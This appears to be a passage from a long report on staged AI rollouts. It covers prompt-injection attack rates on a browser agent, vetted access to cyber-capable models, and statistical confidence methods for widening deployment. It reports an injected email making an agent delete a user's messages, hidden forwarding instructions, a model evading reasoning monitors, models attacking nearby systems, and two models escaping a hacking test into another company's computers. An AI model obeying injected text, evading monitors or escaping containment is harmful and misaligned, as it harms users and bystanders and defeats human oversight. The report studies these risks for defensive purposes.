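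The main danger was prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email to trick the agent. In one test, an email claimed that security required the user to delete her messages, and the agent deleted them without asking her. Anthropic tried 123 attacks based on 29 scenarios, and the new defences cut the success rate from 23.6% to 11.2%. In a separate test of four browser-specific attack types, such as form fields invisible to people, the rate fell from 35.7% to zero.

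The programmer Simon Willison (2025) called 11.2% "still a catastrophic failure rate" and doubted that such an agent should be released without complete protection. Anthropic had run the tests in an autonomous mode that it didn't recommend. By default, the agent asked users before publishing, making a purchase or sharing personal data, and Anthropic blocked it from certain types of site, including financial services. Those limits make the pilot easier to defend, although they depend partly on users reading each request before approving it.

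Anthropic then widened access in steps:

| Date | Who could use the agent | Attack success rate published with the step |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 1,000 Max subscribers | 11.2% |
| November 2025 | All Max subscribers | 1.4% with the best model, on a new test |
| 18 December 2025 | Pro, Team and Enterprise customers as well | No new rate in the release notes |
| By late August 2026 | All paid plans, as a finished product | 0–0.3% with the newest models, on a harder test |

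The December date comes from Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome Release Notes*. When Anthropic later replaced the agent's side panel, it again started with some customers, this time those on the Max and Team plans, and left the browser agent off by default for Enterprise customers (*The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork*).

The rates in the table come from different tests, so they don't form a single trend. In November 2025, Anthropic used an automated attacker that combined known techniques and had 100 attempts in each environment. Against the older Sonnet 4, it succeeded 10.7% of the time with the original safeguards and 2.0% with improved ones. Against the newer Opus 4.5, the figures were 7.6% and 1.4%. Most of the improvement therefore came from the safeguards rather than the newer model.

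Those safeguards did much worse against stronger attacks. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* describes a later test with attacks from professional testers. Of these attacks, 16.7% succeeded against Opus 4.5 with the best safeguards of November 2025, about 12 times the 1.4% rate published that November. Anthropic had also changed its grading and the model's settings, so the two rates aren't strictly comparable. Even so, subscribers who joined that winter were probably less safe from a skilled attacker than the 1.4% rate suggested.

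By the general release, the agent no longer needed a person's approval for every action. A separate classifier blocks any action that doesn't match the user's request. With this check and another that scans web pages, no test attack succeeded against Sonnet 5 or Opus 5, and 0.3% succeeded against Fable 5, all in low-severity scenarios. Anthropic calls prompt injection a "moving target", and the record of Opus 4.5 shows that zero successful attacks in one test is weak evidence that an agent will resist the next kind of attack.

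Successful attacks can become more frequent as an agent gains users, even if each attack is less likely to succeed. If each user opens 50 pages a day with the agent and one page in 100,000 contains an attack, then with 1,000 users and a success rate of 11.2%, one attack succeeds about every 18 days. With a million users and a rate of 1.4%, seven succeed every day. Attackers also have more reason to write attacks for an agent with a million users, so the volunteers' experience would tend to understate the risk to later users.

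Anthropic recruited volunteers because its own testing couldn't reproduce the sites people visit, the requests they make and the attacks they encounter. It now trains its models on a library of attacks drawn from automated attackers, outside testers and monitoring of real use. But the published rates all come from deliberate attacks in tests, so they don't show how much the 1,000 volunteers contributed to the improvement.

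### Vetted access to frontier models

In 2026, the leading AI companies began to restrict some new models to selected organisations because the models could find and exploit flaws in software.

#### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says the company did so because the model could outperform all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting security flaws. One flaw it found had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years and let an attacker remotely crash any machine running it. Anthropic offered $100 million in usage credits and said it didn't plan to make the model generally available.

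The aim of Project Glasswing was to let defenders repair software before attackers got a similar model. By 2 June the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). The company estimated that a major attack on most of the partners could affect more than 100 million people.

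The number of flaws found is a poor measure of protection, because people still have to confirm each flaw, write a fix and install it. Anthropic said this work had become the bottleneck. If a maintainer takes two months to fix a flaw and hospitals take four more to install the new version, a five-month head start ends a month before the hospitals are protected.

This head start lasted about five months. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to 12 months. On 1 September, OpenAI announced that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI put safeguards on the model, so attackers didn't automatically gain these abilities, but the defenders no longer had them to themselves.

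#### GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5

OpenAI first gave GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, to about 20 partners whom the US government had approved. That gave officials a say over which customers got access, as well as over the model itself.

Anthropic developed Fable, a model line with Mythos-level abilities and safeguards that block or limit risky work. On 2 June, it wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards robust enough to release such abilities to everyone, but it released Fable 5 to the public before the end of the month. Anthropic had said the difficulty was making safeguards both strong and precise, so it may have been able to release Fable because its safeguards also block some harmless work.

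Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives some idea of how much the public version's safeguards reduce performance in a later release. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. On a test of scientific research, the public version scored 74.6% and the restricted one 75.3%. The table lists only the restricted version's scores on the cybersecurity tests, so it doesn't show how much legitimate security work the public version blocks.

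In June the US government issued an export control directive ordering Anthropic to suspend all access to Fable 5 and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. The suspension was brief, according to Arab News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*. After the government agreed, Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to a group of US organisations. A water company in another country could pass Anthropic's security checks and still be outside that group. The US government has since created a voluntary process for examining the most powerful models before release.

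#### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened its safeguards. On 3 September it opened the model to members of Daybreak, its programme for cyber defenders, and it widened access within days. OpenAI reserved advanced cybersecurity work for a small group of testers and planned to include more defenders later through a tier called Daybreak Blue (*Path to Astra*, 2026).

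OpenAI used vetting differently from Anthropic in April. It restricted one dangerous function and released the rest of the model, so ordinary users had to wait only days. This approach depends on the model and its filters recognising dangerous requests. In tests with prompts designed to get around its rules, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The filters may stop some of the remaining 8.5%, but a persistent attacker can try many times. OpenAI also expected the safeguards to interrupt legitimate work, including some with no obvious connection to security.

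Vetting users does nothing about a second danger OpenAI identified, that the model might take harmful actions nobody asked for. In a test that tempted models to attack the computers around them instead of solving their task, GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of cases, and Astra never did. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that Astra sometimes succeeded when testers told it to evade the systems that monitor its reasoning. If an agent leaves its assigned task unnoticed, the customer's trustworthiness and good security offer little protection.

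#### Gemini 4 Argon

On 30 September Google released Gemini 4 Argon to members of its Fairwind Program, which had signed up more than 650 organisations since 3 September. Riley (2026), in *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders*, reports that Google was still strengthening safeguards against cyberattacks and weapons development. Google checks each applicant and forbids members to resell or share access, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks*. Google says early testers found a flaw in hospital software that exposed personal information and that other advanced models had missed.

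The wider release came 13 days later. Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced it in *Gemini 4 Argon* on 13 October for developers, businesses, scientists and consumers. Consumers needed a Pro or Ultra subscription, and free users still had to wait (Engadget, *Google's Gemini 4 Argon is now available in the Gemini app*).

The defenders' experience was only partial evidence for that release. Fairwind members and Google's own teams had a version without the cyber guardrails, while the public got one designed to refuse dangerous requests. Thirteen days of use by security experts could show what their version can do, but not how often the public version would refuse a harmless question or how easily a stranger could trick it.

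#### Access at the end of the year

By December 2026 the companies had settled on similar arrangements. Most customers get a powerful model with safeguards, and organisations that pass a check can use more of its cyber abilities. In October Anthropic divided its verification programme for security professionals into three levels of access and moved the Glasswing partners into one of them. It offers Mythos 5.2 to vetted cyber defenders and life scientists, and by default keeps their data for 30 days to look for misuse. This monitoring matters because an honest organisation may have a dishonest employee or a stolen password.

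These arrangements haven't removed the need to hold some models back altogether, since OpenAI shelved the planned October release of Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra.

### Objections to vetted access

#### Government approval of individual customers

A government may know things about a customer that an AI company can't find out, such as links to a hostile intelligence service. But letting officials approve each customer gives them power over which businesses get a valuable tool first. They could favour the administration's allies, and a rejected company may never learn why it was rejected. The process also becomes slow as the number of customers grows. It is manageable for 20 partners, but Anthropic has said that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced cyber tools.

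The companies have mostly presented their work with the government as cooperation. Google voluntarily gave officials early access to Argon. Anthropic argues that governments are essential to assessing the security risks of AI models, and suggests that an independent body might eventually be best placed to run large security projects such as Glasswing. Such a body could publish its admission criteria and hear appeals. Officials could review the criteria and check a sample of decisions, much as Utah's physicians are to review a sample of renewals in Phase Three.

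#### Unequal access

Glasswing's launch partners included some of the world's richest companies, while a small clinic with its own booking software had no comparable help. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks belong to both Glasswing and Fairwind, so they could improve their security products before smaller competitors had the same tools.

Anthropic says it chose partners by how many people depend on their software. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) describes the same priority, with internet-critical companies and open-source maintainers first. The argument is strong for shared software, because when the maintainers of Linux repair a flaw, everyone who installs the update benefits, including people with no access to the model. Anthropic also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations, a small sum compared with the $100 million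 in credits for the model.

The argument is much weaker for software that only one clinic uses, because no partner has a reason to examine it. It also doesn't justify the commercial advantage early partners gain in ordinary work, since Argon can write legal and financial documents in addition to finding security flaws. Google had said that paying developers and Ultra subscribers would be among the first to get Argon after the vetted stage. Ability to pay has little to do with how safely someone will use an agent, though it is a normal basis for selling a product.

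#### Early users who differ from later ones

Vetted users are often experts with colleagues who check their work. Google reports that Argon increased the amount of code its agents submitted internally by more than 35% and cut the share of changes that engineers had to undo by nearly a third (Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users*). But a small business that lets the same agent change its payment system may have no one who can spot a mistake.

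Anthropic makes a similar point about its own staff, arguing that internal testing can't reproduce ordinary browsing. Its pilot moved towards more typical users, but Anthropic advised them to avoid financial, legal and medical sites. This protected the volunteers but gave the company less evidence about the sites where mistakes do the most damage. An operator could add a later, more closely reviewed group with the missing kinds of users and tasks before opening the agent to everyone.

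#### Capacity limits presented as caution

A company that lacks the computing capacity to serve everyone has a reason to restrict access whether or not its model is dangerous. Calling the restriction a safety measure makes the product sound powerful and may please regulators.

Outsiders can partly check this by looking at whether access depends on how dangerous a model is or on how much computing power it needs. In Anthropic's case, it now seems to depend on danger. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model and presumably need similar computing power, yet only Mythos requires vetting. Anthropic also cut the price of Mythos models by about two-thirds between the April preview and version 5.2 without opening them to everyone. Mythos Preview had no public version to compare with in April, so a shortage of computing power could have been a second reason for limiting access to it.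 Google opened Argon in October at half its later price, which suggests that it had spare capacity by then but is weak evidence about September.

### People who never opted in

A volunteer can accept a risk only for herself, but an agent that reads her email also reads messages from friends, patients or clients who have never heard of the pilot. In one of Anthropic's examples, hidden instructions tell an agent to forward every email that contains the word "confidential" to an attacker. If the volunteer's agent followed such instructions, it would expose her correspondents' private messages as well as her own.

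The philosopher Ibo van de Poel argues that introducing a new technology into society is a kind of experiment, because some of its effects become known only in use. *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2016) lists his 16 conditions for running such an experiment responsibly. Several describe a careful staged rollout. There should be no other reasonable way to learn about the risks, and those in charge should contain and monitor them, expand gradually and be willing to stop. Other conditions concern benefits, responsibilities and fairness.

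Ordinary medical consent doesn't work well here. Nobody can list everyone a driverless car may pass, and a single refusal would keep it off the road. Van de Poel's conditions therefore ask that the people affected:

- know about the experiment
- have a democratically legitimate body approve it
- can influence how it runs and when it stops
- can withdraw from it

He also asks for extra protection for vulnerable people, a fair distribution of risks and benefits, and the reversal of harm or, where that is impossible, compensation.

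Driverless cars meet some of these conditions. California's agencies have legal authority to approve, restrict and stop a service, and markings on the cars let pedestrians recognize them. But pedestrians can't withdraw without leaving the street. People may also disagree about which body has the right to approve a service. In 2023, a state commission allowed driverless taxis to expand in San Francisco over the objections of city officials. The commission answers to more voters than those officials do, but the city's residents shared their streets with the cars.

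The browser pilot met fewer of the conditions for people outside it. Anthropic limited the risk by starting with 1,000 users and blocking some sites, but people who corresponded with the volunteers had no notice and no simple way to withdraw. An operator could do better by requiring the user's confirmation before an agent forwards anything another person wrote, and by labelling messages the agent sends. These measures would prevent some of the harm and let people know when they are dealing with an agent, though they wouldn't amount to consent.

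With cyber models, almost anyone whose bank or hospital uses computers is a bystander. Review by the US government gives Americans some democratic control, but people in other countries depend on the same software and have no vote. The condition that people know about the experiment is also hard to meet, because publishing an unrepaired flaw would help attackers. For many flaws, Anthropic partly solved this by publishing a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the full description that doesn't reveal the flaw. Once a repair is available, Anthropic can release the description and anyone can use the hash to check that it hasn't changed.

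In July 2026, as Arab News reported, OpenAI revealed that two of its models, one of them not yet released, had escaped from an isolated test of their hacking skills and broken into computers belonging to another AI company, Hugging Face. Hugging Face became an unwilling participant in the test before any early users had been chosen, so van de Poel's conditions should apply to internal testing too.

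Withholding a model also affects people who had no say in the decision. Argon's early testers found the flaw in hospital software only because they had access, and each week of delay would have left patients' information exposed for longer. Van de Poel's conditions provide no way to weigh the harm of delay against the danger of giving an attacker the same model, but they do entitle bystanders to compensation when a release causes them irreversible harm. Car insurance already works on that principle, since an injured pedestrian can claim without having agreed to the car being on the road.

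## How much safe operation justifies a wider stage

When an agent completes a stage without harming anyone, its operator has to decide how much wider the next stage can be. Comparing the agent with a control group doesn't show how many people it would injure at full scale, so the operator also needs to know how high the failure rate could still be despite the clean record.

### The rule of three

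Suppose each request has the same chance p of ending in an injury, and requests are independent. The chance that n requests in a row go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. An unsafe agent would rarely produce a long clean record, so the operator looks for the failure rate at which such a record would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p, so:

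p ≈ 3/n

If an agent completes n trials without a failure, the rule of three gives 3/n as a 95% upper bound on its failure rate. An agent with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of completing them all without a failure. This doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the true rate is below 3/n, because that also depends on how plausible a high rate was before the trials.

The invented nationwide prescription agent handles 10,000 requests in a month as a 1% canary. If none of them injures a patient, the upper bound on the injury rate is 3 in 10,000. At the full volume of 1,000,000 requests a month, that rate would injure 300 patients, three times the true number in the example.

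The same calculation works for a service of any size. If the service handles N requests in some period, a canary with share f handles fN of them. If the canary has no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/(fN) per request. Multiplying by N gives an upper bound of 3/f expected failures over an equal period at full scale.

| Canary's share of requests | Failures a month at full scale that a clean month still allows |
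|---|---|
| 1% | 300 |
| 5% | 60 |
| 10% | 30 |
| 50% | 6 |
| 100% | 3 |

A larger service does not lower the bound on monthly injuries after full release. Its canary handles more requests and so gives a tighter upper bound on the injury rate, but full release then applies that rate to more people. Running the canary for longer does help. If a 1% canary runs for a year and handles 120,000 requests without an injury, the bound falls to 25 injuries a month at full release. Lowering it to one a month would require 3,000,000 requests without an injury, which would take 25 years at 1% or three months at full scale.

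The bound rises if the operator has seen injuries. One injury in n requests gives a bound of about 4.7/n, and two give about 6.3/n. The bound also rises if some injuries go unreported. If the operator hears about only half of them, a month with no reported injuries at 1% is consistent with up to 600 injuries a month at full scale, instead of 300.

Utah's agent had completed fewer than 600 renewals by the end of September 2026. Even if every one had gone well, the upper bound on its failure rate would be no lower than about 1 in 200. Physicians were also approving renewals in advance, so those cases provide even less evidence about how the agent would do alone.

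### Miles without a death

The rule of three is especially hard to satisfy for cars, because human drivers kill people so rarely per mile. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) cites Kalra and Paddock's calculation that a driverless car would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it is no deadlier than the average American driver. That average is about one death per 100 million miles. At exactly that rate, the rule of three gives 300 million miles. The 275 million figure corresponds to a slightly higher rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

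A newcomer with ten cars, each driving 100 miles a day, would need about 750 years to reach the required mileage. Waymo's 271.3 million miles are almost enough, but counting the death of the motorcyclist who ran into one of its cars in Phoenix would raise the requirement to about 435 million. Waymo also changed its software many times over those miles, so no single version has driven close to that many.

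Aviation has an even stricter target. Rules in the United States and Europe translate into at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour, which would take three billion hours without such a failure to demonstrate this way. For design faults, Western aviation regulators therefore accept proof that the manufacturer followed strict development practices, and don't ask for a statistical demonstration. Britain's nuclear regulator asks for evidence of good development and for independent checks that include statistical testing, although the systems it assesses this way usually have less strict targets.

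#### Using what the assessor already knows

The rule of three leaves out everything the assessor knew before the trial. Bayesian inference includes that knowledge through a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible failure rates, which the assessor updates as results arrive. But nobody can justify an exact probability for every possible rate. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor supplies only one or two probabilities that she can defend, then uses the most pessimistic result from all the priors consistent with them.

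In one such analysis, which Bishop and colleagues cite, an assessor is 90% sure that a car is at least 100 times safer than the human average. This reduces the requirement from 275 million miles without a death to 69 million. In the worst case, there is a 10% chance that the car is just below the required standard. Such a car would drive 69 million miles without a death about 47% of the time, while the much safer car would almost always do so. The odds in favour of the safer car therefore rise from 9 to 1 to about 19 to 1, a probability of 95%.

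Sixty-nine million miles is still too far to drive before the first public ride. The reduction also depends on being 90% sure that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers, which is hard to justify before the car has driven much.

### Claiming safety for a limited time

Bishop and colleagues ask how much more an agent can operate with a high enough chance of causing no mishap, given its safe operation so far. They call this amount of future operation the confidence horizon. For now, an operator who will review the rollout again in six months only needs the horizon to extend to that review, rather than cover the agent's whole life. A mishap can be a death, an injury or a dangerous near miss, as long as the definition stays the same.

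A clean record alone is weak evidence that an agent will operate safely, even in the near future. If every failure rate from 0 to 100% seemed equally plausible at the start, an agent that has completed one period without failure has only about a 50% chance of completing another of the same length, and about a 17% chance of completing one five times as long.

The method starts with P, the prior probability that the system has no dangerous fault. If there is no such fault, the system's design will never cause a mishap. Otherwise, each task has some unknown chance q of a mishap.

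#### The worst case

Suppose the system has completed N tasks without a mishap, and the next stage will contain kN tasks, so k is future operation divided by past operation. Let x be the chance that a faulty system would have survived the first N tasks:

x = (1 − q)ᴺ

The chance that it would survive both the past and the future tasks is xᵏ⁺¹. Averaging over the two possibilities, faultless and faulty, the chance of surviving the past tasks was P + (1 − P)x. The chance of surviving all of them was P + (1 − P)xᵏ⁺¹. Dividing the second expression by the first gives the chance of a clean future after a clean past:

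chance of no mishap = [P + (1 − P)xᵏ⁺¹] ÷ [P + (1 − P)x]

Nobody knows x, so the method uses whichever value between 0 and 1 makes the result lowest. For P = 0.9 and k = 5:

| Chance x that a faulty system would have survived so far | Chance of no mishap in the next stage |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 98.9% |
| 0.5 | 94.9% |
| 0.69 | 94.0% |
| 0.9 | 96.3% |
| 1 | 100% |

At x = 0, a faulty system would already have failed, so a system with a clean record must be faultless. At x = 1, the fault is so rare that it never causes a failure. The minimum is 94%, as Bishop and colleagues report. In the prescription example, with 10,000 clean requests so far, this minimum occurs when the fault injures one patient in about 27,000. Such a fault would probably injure no one in the first 10,000 requests and then injure about two patients in the next 50,000.

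Spreading the doubt over many possible failure rates can't make the result worse. For a given average value of x, the average of xᵏ⁺¹ is lowest when x takes a single value, because the curve of xᵏ⁺¹ bends upwards. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, proved that the worst prior puts all the doubt on a single failure rate, so an assessor needs to supply only P.

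#### How much prior confidence each step needs

A clean record raises confidence furthest above the prior when the next stage is modest. If the prior probability that the agent has no faults, P, is 0.5, a year of clean operation gives at least an 82% chance of another clean year for a fleet of the same size. If P is 0.9, the chance is at least 97%. As the future period grows, this minimum falls back towards P, because any fault will eventually show up in operation.

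Bishop and colleagues list the prior probability an assessor needs for each size of step:

| Next stage, compared with all operation so far | P needed for a 90% chance of no mishap | For 95% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-fifth as much | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| The same amount | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| 5 times as much | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 10 times as much | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| 100 times as much | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

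Full release involves 100 times as much operation as a 1% canary over the same period. In that row, P has to be almost as high as the chance the operator wants to claim, so the canary has added almost nothing to the operator's confidence. If the next stage is one-fifth the size of the record so far, a P of only 0.5 is enough for a 95% chance. The chance to require depends on the operator's risk budget.

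### When use keeps growing

The horizon is an amount of operation, measured in tasks or vehicle-months, so a growing fleet completes it in less calendar time.

Suppose an operator adds the same number of cars every month from the start. The number of cars grows in proportion to time, so their total operation grows with the square of time. If t is the time so far and h is the horizon in calendar time, the total by the end of the horizon must be k + 1 times the total so far:

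(t + h)² = (k + 1)t²

h = (√(k + 1) − 1) × t

With k = 5, a fleet that adds the same number of cars each month has a horizon 1.45 times as long as its past operation, however many cars it adds. After one clean year, the horizon is about 17 months, compared with five years for a fleet of constant size.

Software use often grows by a percentage instead. If the number of users doubles every month, total use also roughly doubles every month. The operator with k = 5 then always has a horizon of about 2.6 months, however long her clean record is, because 2 to the power of 2.6 is about 6.

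A sudden increase shortens the horizon. In one of the paper's examples, a factory has produced cars at a constant rate for five years and the horizon is 7.2 years. When a second, identical factory opens, the horizon drops to 5.8 years. If production quadruples instead, the horizon drops to 4.5 years and takes about three years to recover.

The drop is much larger when a pilot turns into mass production. In another example, five vehicles run for two years in a restricted environment, such as a mine. With k = 5 and no new vehicles, their horizon would be ten years. Once the operator starts adding ten vehicles a month, it falls to ten months. If she adds three a month for the first year and ten a month after that, the horizon never falls below 15.4 months. The slower start gives her more time to react to a problem before the permitted risk runs out.

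The method can also set the size of each step in an early test. Suppose an assessor is 80% sure that a car's accident rate is negligible over a short test, and requires a 90% chance of no mishap. This allows k = 3, so the cars can be driven for up to three times as many vehicle-months as they have already completed without a mishap. The operator runs one car for the first month, three for the second and nine for the third. If there are no mishaps, she then has 13 vehicle-months of experience and can run for another 39, enough for the nine cars to continue for 4.3 months.

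Each step in such a sequence carries its own permitted risk, but the total risk is limited. If P is the correct probability that the system has no fault, then the chance, judged from the start, that it ever causes a mishap is at most 1 − P, however many stages follow.

### Where the method stops working

Bishop and colleagues limit their method to simple machines in controlled places and to the early operation of more complex ones. Their reasons for these limits apply to most AI agents.

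#### Faultless systems are rare

Only simple systems can plausibly have a substantial probability of containing no dangerous fault. Examples might include a monitor that brakes when a laser sensor detects a fixed obstacle, or a rule that stops a prescription agent from renewing controlled drugs, since engineers can check the rule against a list. Nobody could reasonably be 90% sure that a language model's judgement of patients' symptoms has no dangerous fault.

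For complex systems, the assessor can claim instead that the failure rate is probably below some very small limit. If she is 90% sure that the prescription agent injures fewer than one patient in 10 million, a rate at that limit adds only about 0.5% to the risk over the next 50,000 requests, but could add almost 10% over a month at full scale. The claim is therefore strong enough for early stages but too weak for full release. A clean record can't strengthen it, because the worst case always has the failure rate at the chosen limit. The operator needs other evidence, such as more simulation, to lower the limit.

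#### Nobody can measure P directly

Strigini and Povyakalo suggest two kinds of support for P. A developer may have built a series of similar systems that turned out to be faultless, or may know from experience what share of faults its checks catch. Both are hard to establish because even a system that has run for decades without failing may have a fault nobody has triggered. A new kind of AI agent also has few similar predecessors.

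Experts may not be good at guessing P. Weather forecasters learn to judge probabilities well because they find out the next day whether they were right, while an expert on critical software may see only a few systems in a career. Past projects also give reason for caution. The early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance of failing to start properly on each flight, and the first version of the Ariane 5 rocket's control system was certain to destroy the rocket. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) proposed experiments to test whether predictions based on this kind of confidence are accurate.

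A small chance that a safety claim is wrong can account for most of the risk. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, imagines that 90% of newly certified airliner models have at most a 1 in 10 million chance of an accident per flight, while the other 10% have a 1 in 100 chance. A passenger on a new model then faces a risk of about 1 in 1,000 per flight, almost all of it from the bad models, so making the good ones safer would hardly reduce it.

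It helps far more to have a backup claim, Strigini's term for a claim that limits the risk even if the model misses its target. If other evidence shows that such a model has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of an accident, the passenger's risk falls to about 1 in 100,000. For a prescription agent, a backup claim might rest on a pharmacist's check or a short first refill. Backup claims matter most at the start, before safe operation has ruled out the worst possibilities.

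#### The system and its use have to stay the same

The calculation assumes that the chance of a mishap will be the same in the future as it was in the past. A software update breaks this assumption, and a change in the weather, the users or the attackers can too. Summer driving is a poor guide to winter driving, and a single test car can't cover all the regions where a fleet will operate. Bishop and colleagues think the method can still work with frequent updates if the developer can show convincingly that none of them makes the system less safe. A developer that changes its agent's model every few months would have to show this each time.

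### After a failure

A single mishap proves that the system has a fault, so P falls to zero and the method is of no further use. This is sensible early on. If a car should have fewer than one serious accident per 100 million kilometres, one in the first 100,000 is a strong warning.

The response makes less sense later, because a large enough fleet will have accidents even if it is acceptably safe. A fleet that averages one serious accident per 100 million kilometres has about a 10% chance of having one in the first 10 million, and a 50% chance by 70 million. Once the fleet has had many accidents, ordinary statistics can measure its rate. Between the first accident and that point, neither approach works well. Repairs may also introduce new faults, and Bishop and colleagues warn that repeated repairs to a machine-learning system might make its failure rate fluctuate without lowering it overall.

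*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) extends the worst-case calculation to systems that have failed. Besides the probability that the system has no fault, the assessor must give probabilities for at least three ranges of failure rate, for example from very rare to frequent. Confidence that a future period will be free of failures then recovers as the system completes more tasks without failing again. With too few ranges, any failure implies under the worst-case prior that the system is almost completely unreliable. Even with enough ranges, confidence in avoiding failure over a very long future period tends to zero, because the system is known to have been faulty.

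#### Incomplete records

Recovery after a failure also depends on whether the log records needless braking separately from missed dangers. Salako and Muhammad calculated this effect for a car's safety monitor. When there are no failures, the distinction makes no difference, and all four of their analyses require the same number of clean decisions for 95% confidence.

After one failure, the amount of further safe operation needed depends heavily on whether the analysis accounts for the type of failure. Suppose the monitor fails after about 900 billion clean decisions. An assessor who ignores the type of failure would need roughly 10 billion more clean decisions to regain 95% confidence, while one who accounts for it would need about 10 trillion. These figures assume that each type of error has some minimum rate, and without that assumption no number of clean decisions would be enough.

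The difference arises because a good monitor might almost never make one of the two types of error, so even one error of that type is strong evidence that a monitor isn't good. This evidence is lost if the log doesn't record types. In that case, Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the confidence for every combination that could have occurred and using the lowest. Two failures of unknown type require three calculations, for two needless interventions, two missed dangers, and one of each.

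The targets are illustrative, and the analysis covers missing labels but not wrong ones. An operator of a prescription agent could still apply the lesson with little effort by recording whether each error was a needless refusal or an unsafe renewal.

Salako and Muhammad also tested the assumption that outcomes are independent. If the assessor allows that they may not be, her worst-case confidence first rises with clean operation and eventually falls towards zero. The fall is reasonable because a very long clean run could mean that conditions have stayed easy. For example, a prescription agent might go months without an error because hardly any of its patients had started a new medicine.

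### Carrying evidence into a new setting

When a rollout moves to a new city or a new list of medicines, the operator must decide how much to rely on the earlier operating record. IEC 61508, an international safety standard, accepts past operation as evidence only for an identical system in identical conditions. This rule prevents false confidence but ignores useful information, since small changes rarely make a system much worse.

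Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, propose counting part of it. Their example is a driverless car that has operated in a city in autumn and winter and will now operate there in spring and summer. The car and its software stay the same. The calculation assumes that:

- the car has had no failures in either season
- before any driving, the assessor is 80% sure that it fails in at most 1 in 10,000 scenarios, in each season separately
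- she is 90% sure that it is at least as safe in summer as in winter

A scenario is a short sequence of events on the road. The last belief rests on measurements showing that 14% of winter scenarios are difficult, compared with 9% of summer ones. The assessor wants to show that the car fails in at most 1 in 1,000 summer scenarios, and the calculation again takes the worst case among all priors that fit her beliefs.

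After 200 clean summer scenarios, her confidence is 84.4% if she ignores the winter record and 89.9% if she includes its 1,000 clean scenarios. In this example, the 1,000 winter scenarios raise her confidence about as much as 120 extra summer ones would.

That is a saving, but the eight-to-one ratio comes from the only numerical example Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues give, so an operator can't use it as a general exchange rate. The benefit levels off as the winter record grows, because more winter evidence can't remove her 10% doubt about whether summer is as safe. Most of her final confidence also comes from the 80% she started with. Without any prior belief, she would need about 2,300 clean summer scenarios to reach 90% confidence, by the reasoning behind the rule of three.

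A more serious problem is that most staged rollouts move from easier settings to harder ones, as Waymo did when it went from city streets to freeways. The method works only if there is good reason to believe that the new setting is no more dangerous than the old one. A new city can also be worse; Waymo's results were weaker in San Francisco than in Phoenix.

#### Testing in harder conditions first

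An operator can make the tests harder than the real task. *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) explains when such tests justify believing that the system will fail no more often in real use than it did in testing. Cases of each type must look the same in the tests as in real use, and the tests must contain a larger share of the types on which the system fails more often.

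For example, suppose a prescription agent makes a harmful mistake in 1 in 1,000 renewals for patients who take many medicines and 1 in 100,000 for everyone else. In a test where half the patients take many medicines, the overall rate is about 1 in 2,000. If only a tenth of real patients take many medicines, the rate in use is about 1 in 9,000. The operator doesn't need to know these failure rates to be confident that use will be safer than the test, as long as she is right about which patients are harder. She could run the test safely in shadow mode.

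Other changes support the same belief with different strength:

- An added safety check can only remove failures if it works as intended, so confidence in it can be very high.
- A repair usually makes a system safer, but sometimes introduces a new fault. The developer's past repairs show how often.
- A better development method makes better systems on average, although a particular new version may still be worse than the one it replaces.

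Salako and colleagues found that similar-sounding statements of improvement can support quite different claims. "The new version is probably no worse" could mean no worse whatever the old version's failure rate, or no worse on average. An operator should write down which she means before using the old version's record to justify a wider stage.

### Widening only where a safety bound holds

In some rollouts, the operator can gradually adjust a number, such as a robot's speed or the strength of an electrical stimulus. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt, an algorithm for such cases. It searches for the best setting while trying to avoid any whose result would fall below a safety threshold.

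SafeOpt starts with at least one setting that people already know is safe. It tries it, measures the result and calculates a range that probably contains the true value. It then adds a new setting to the safe set only if:

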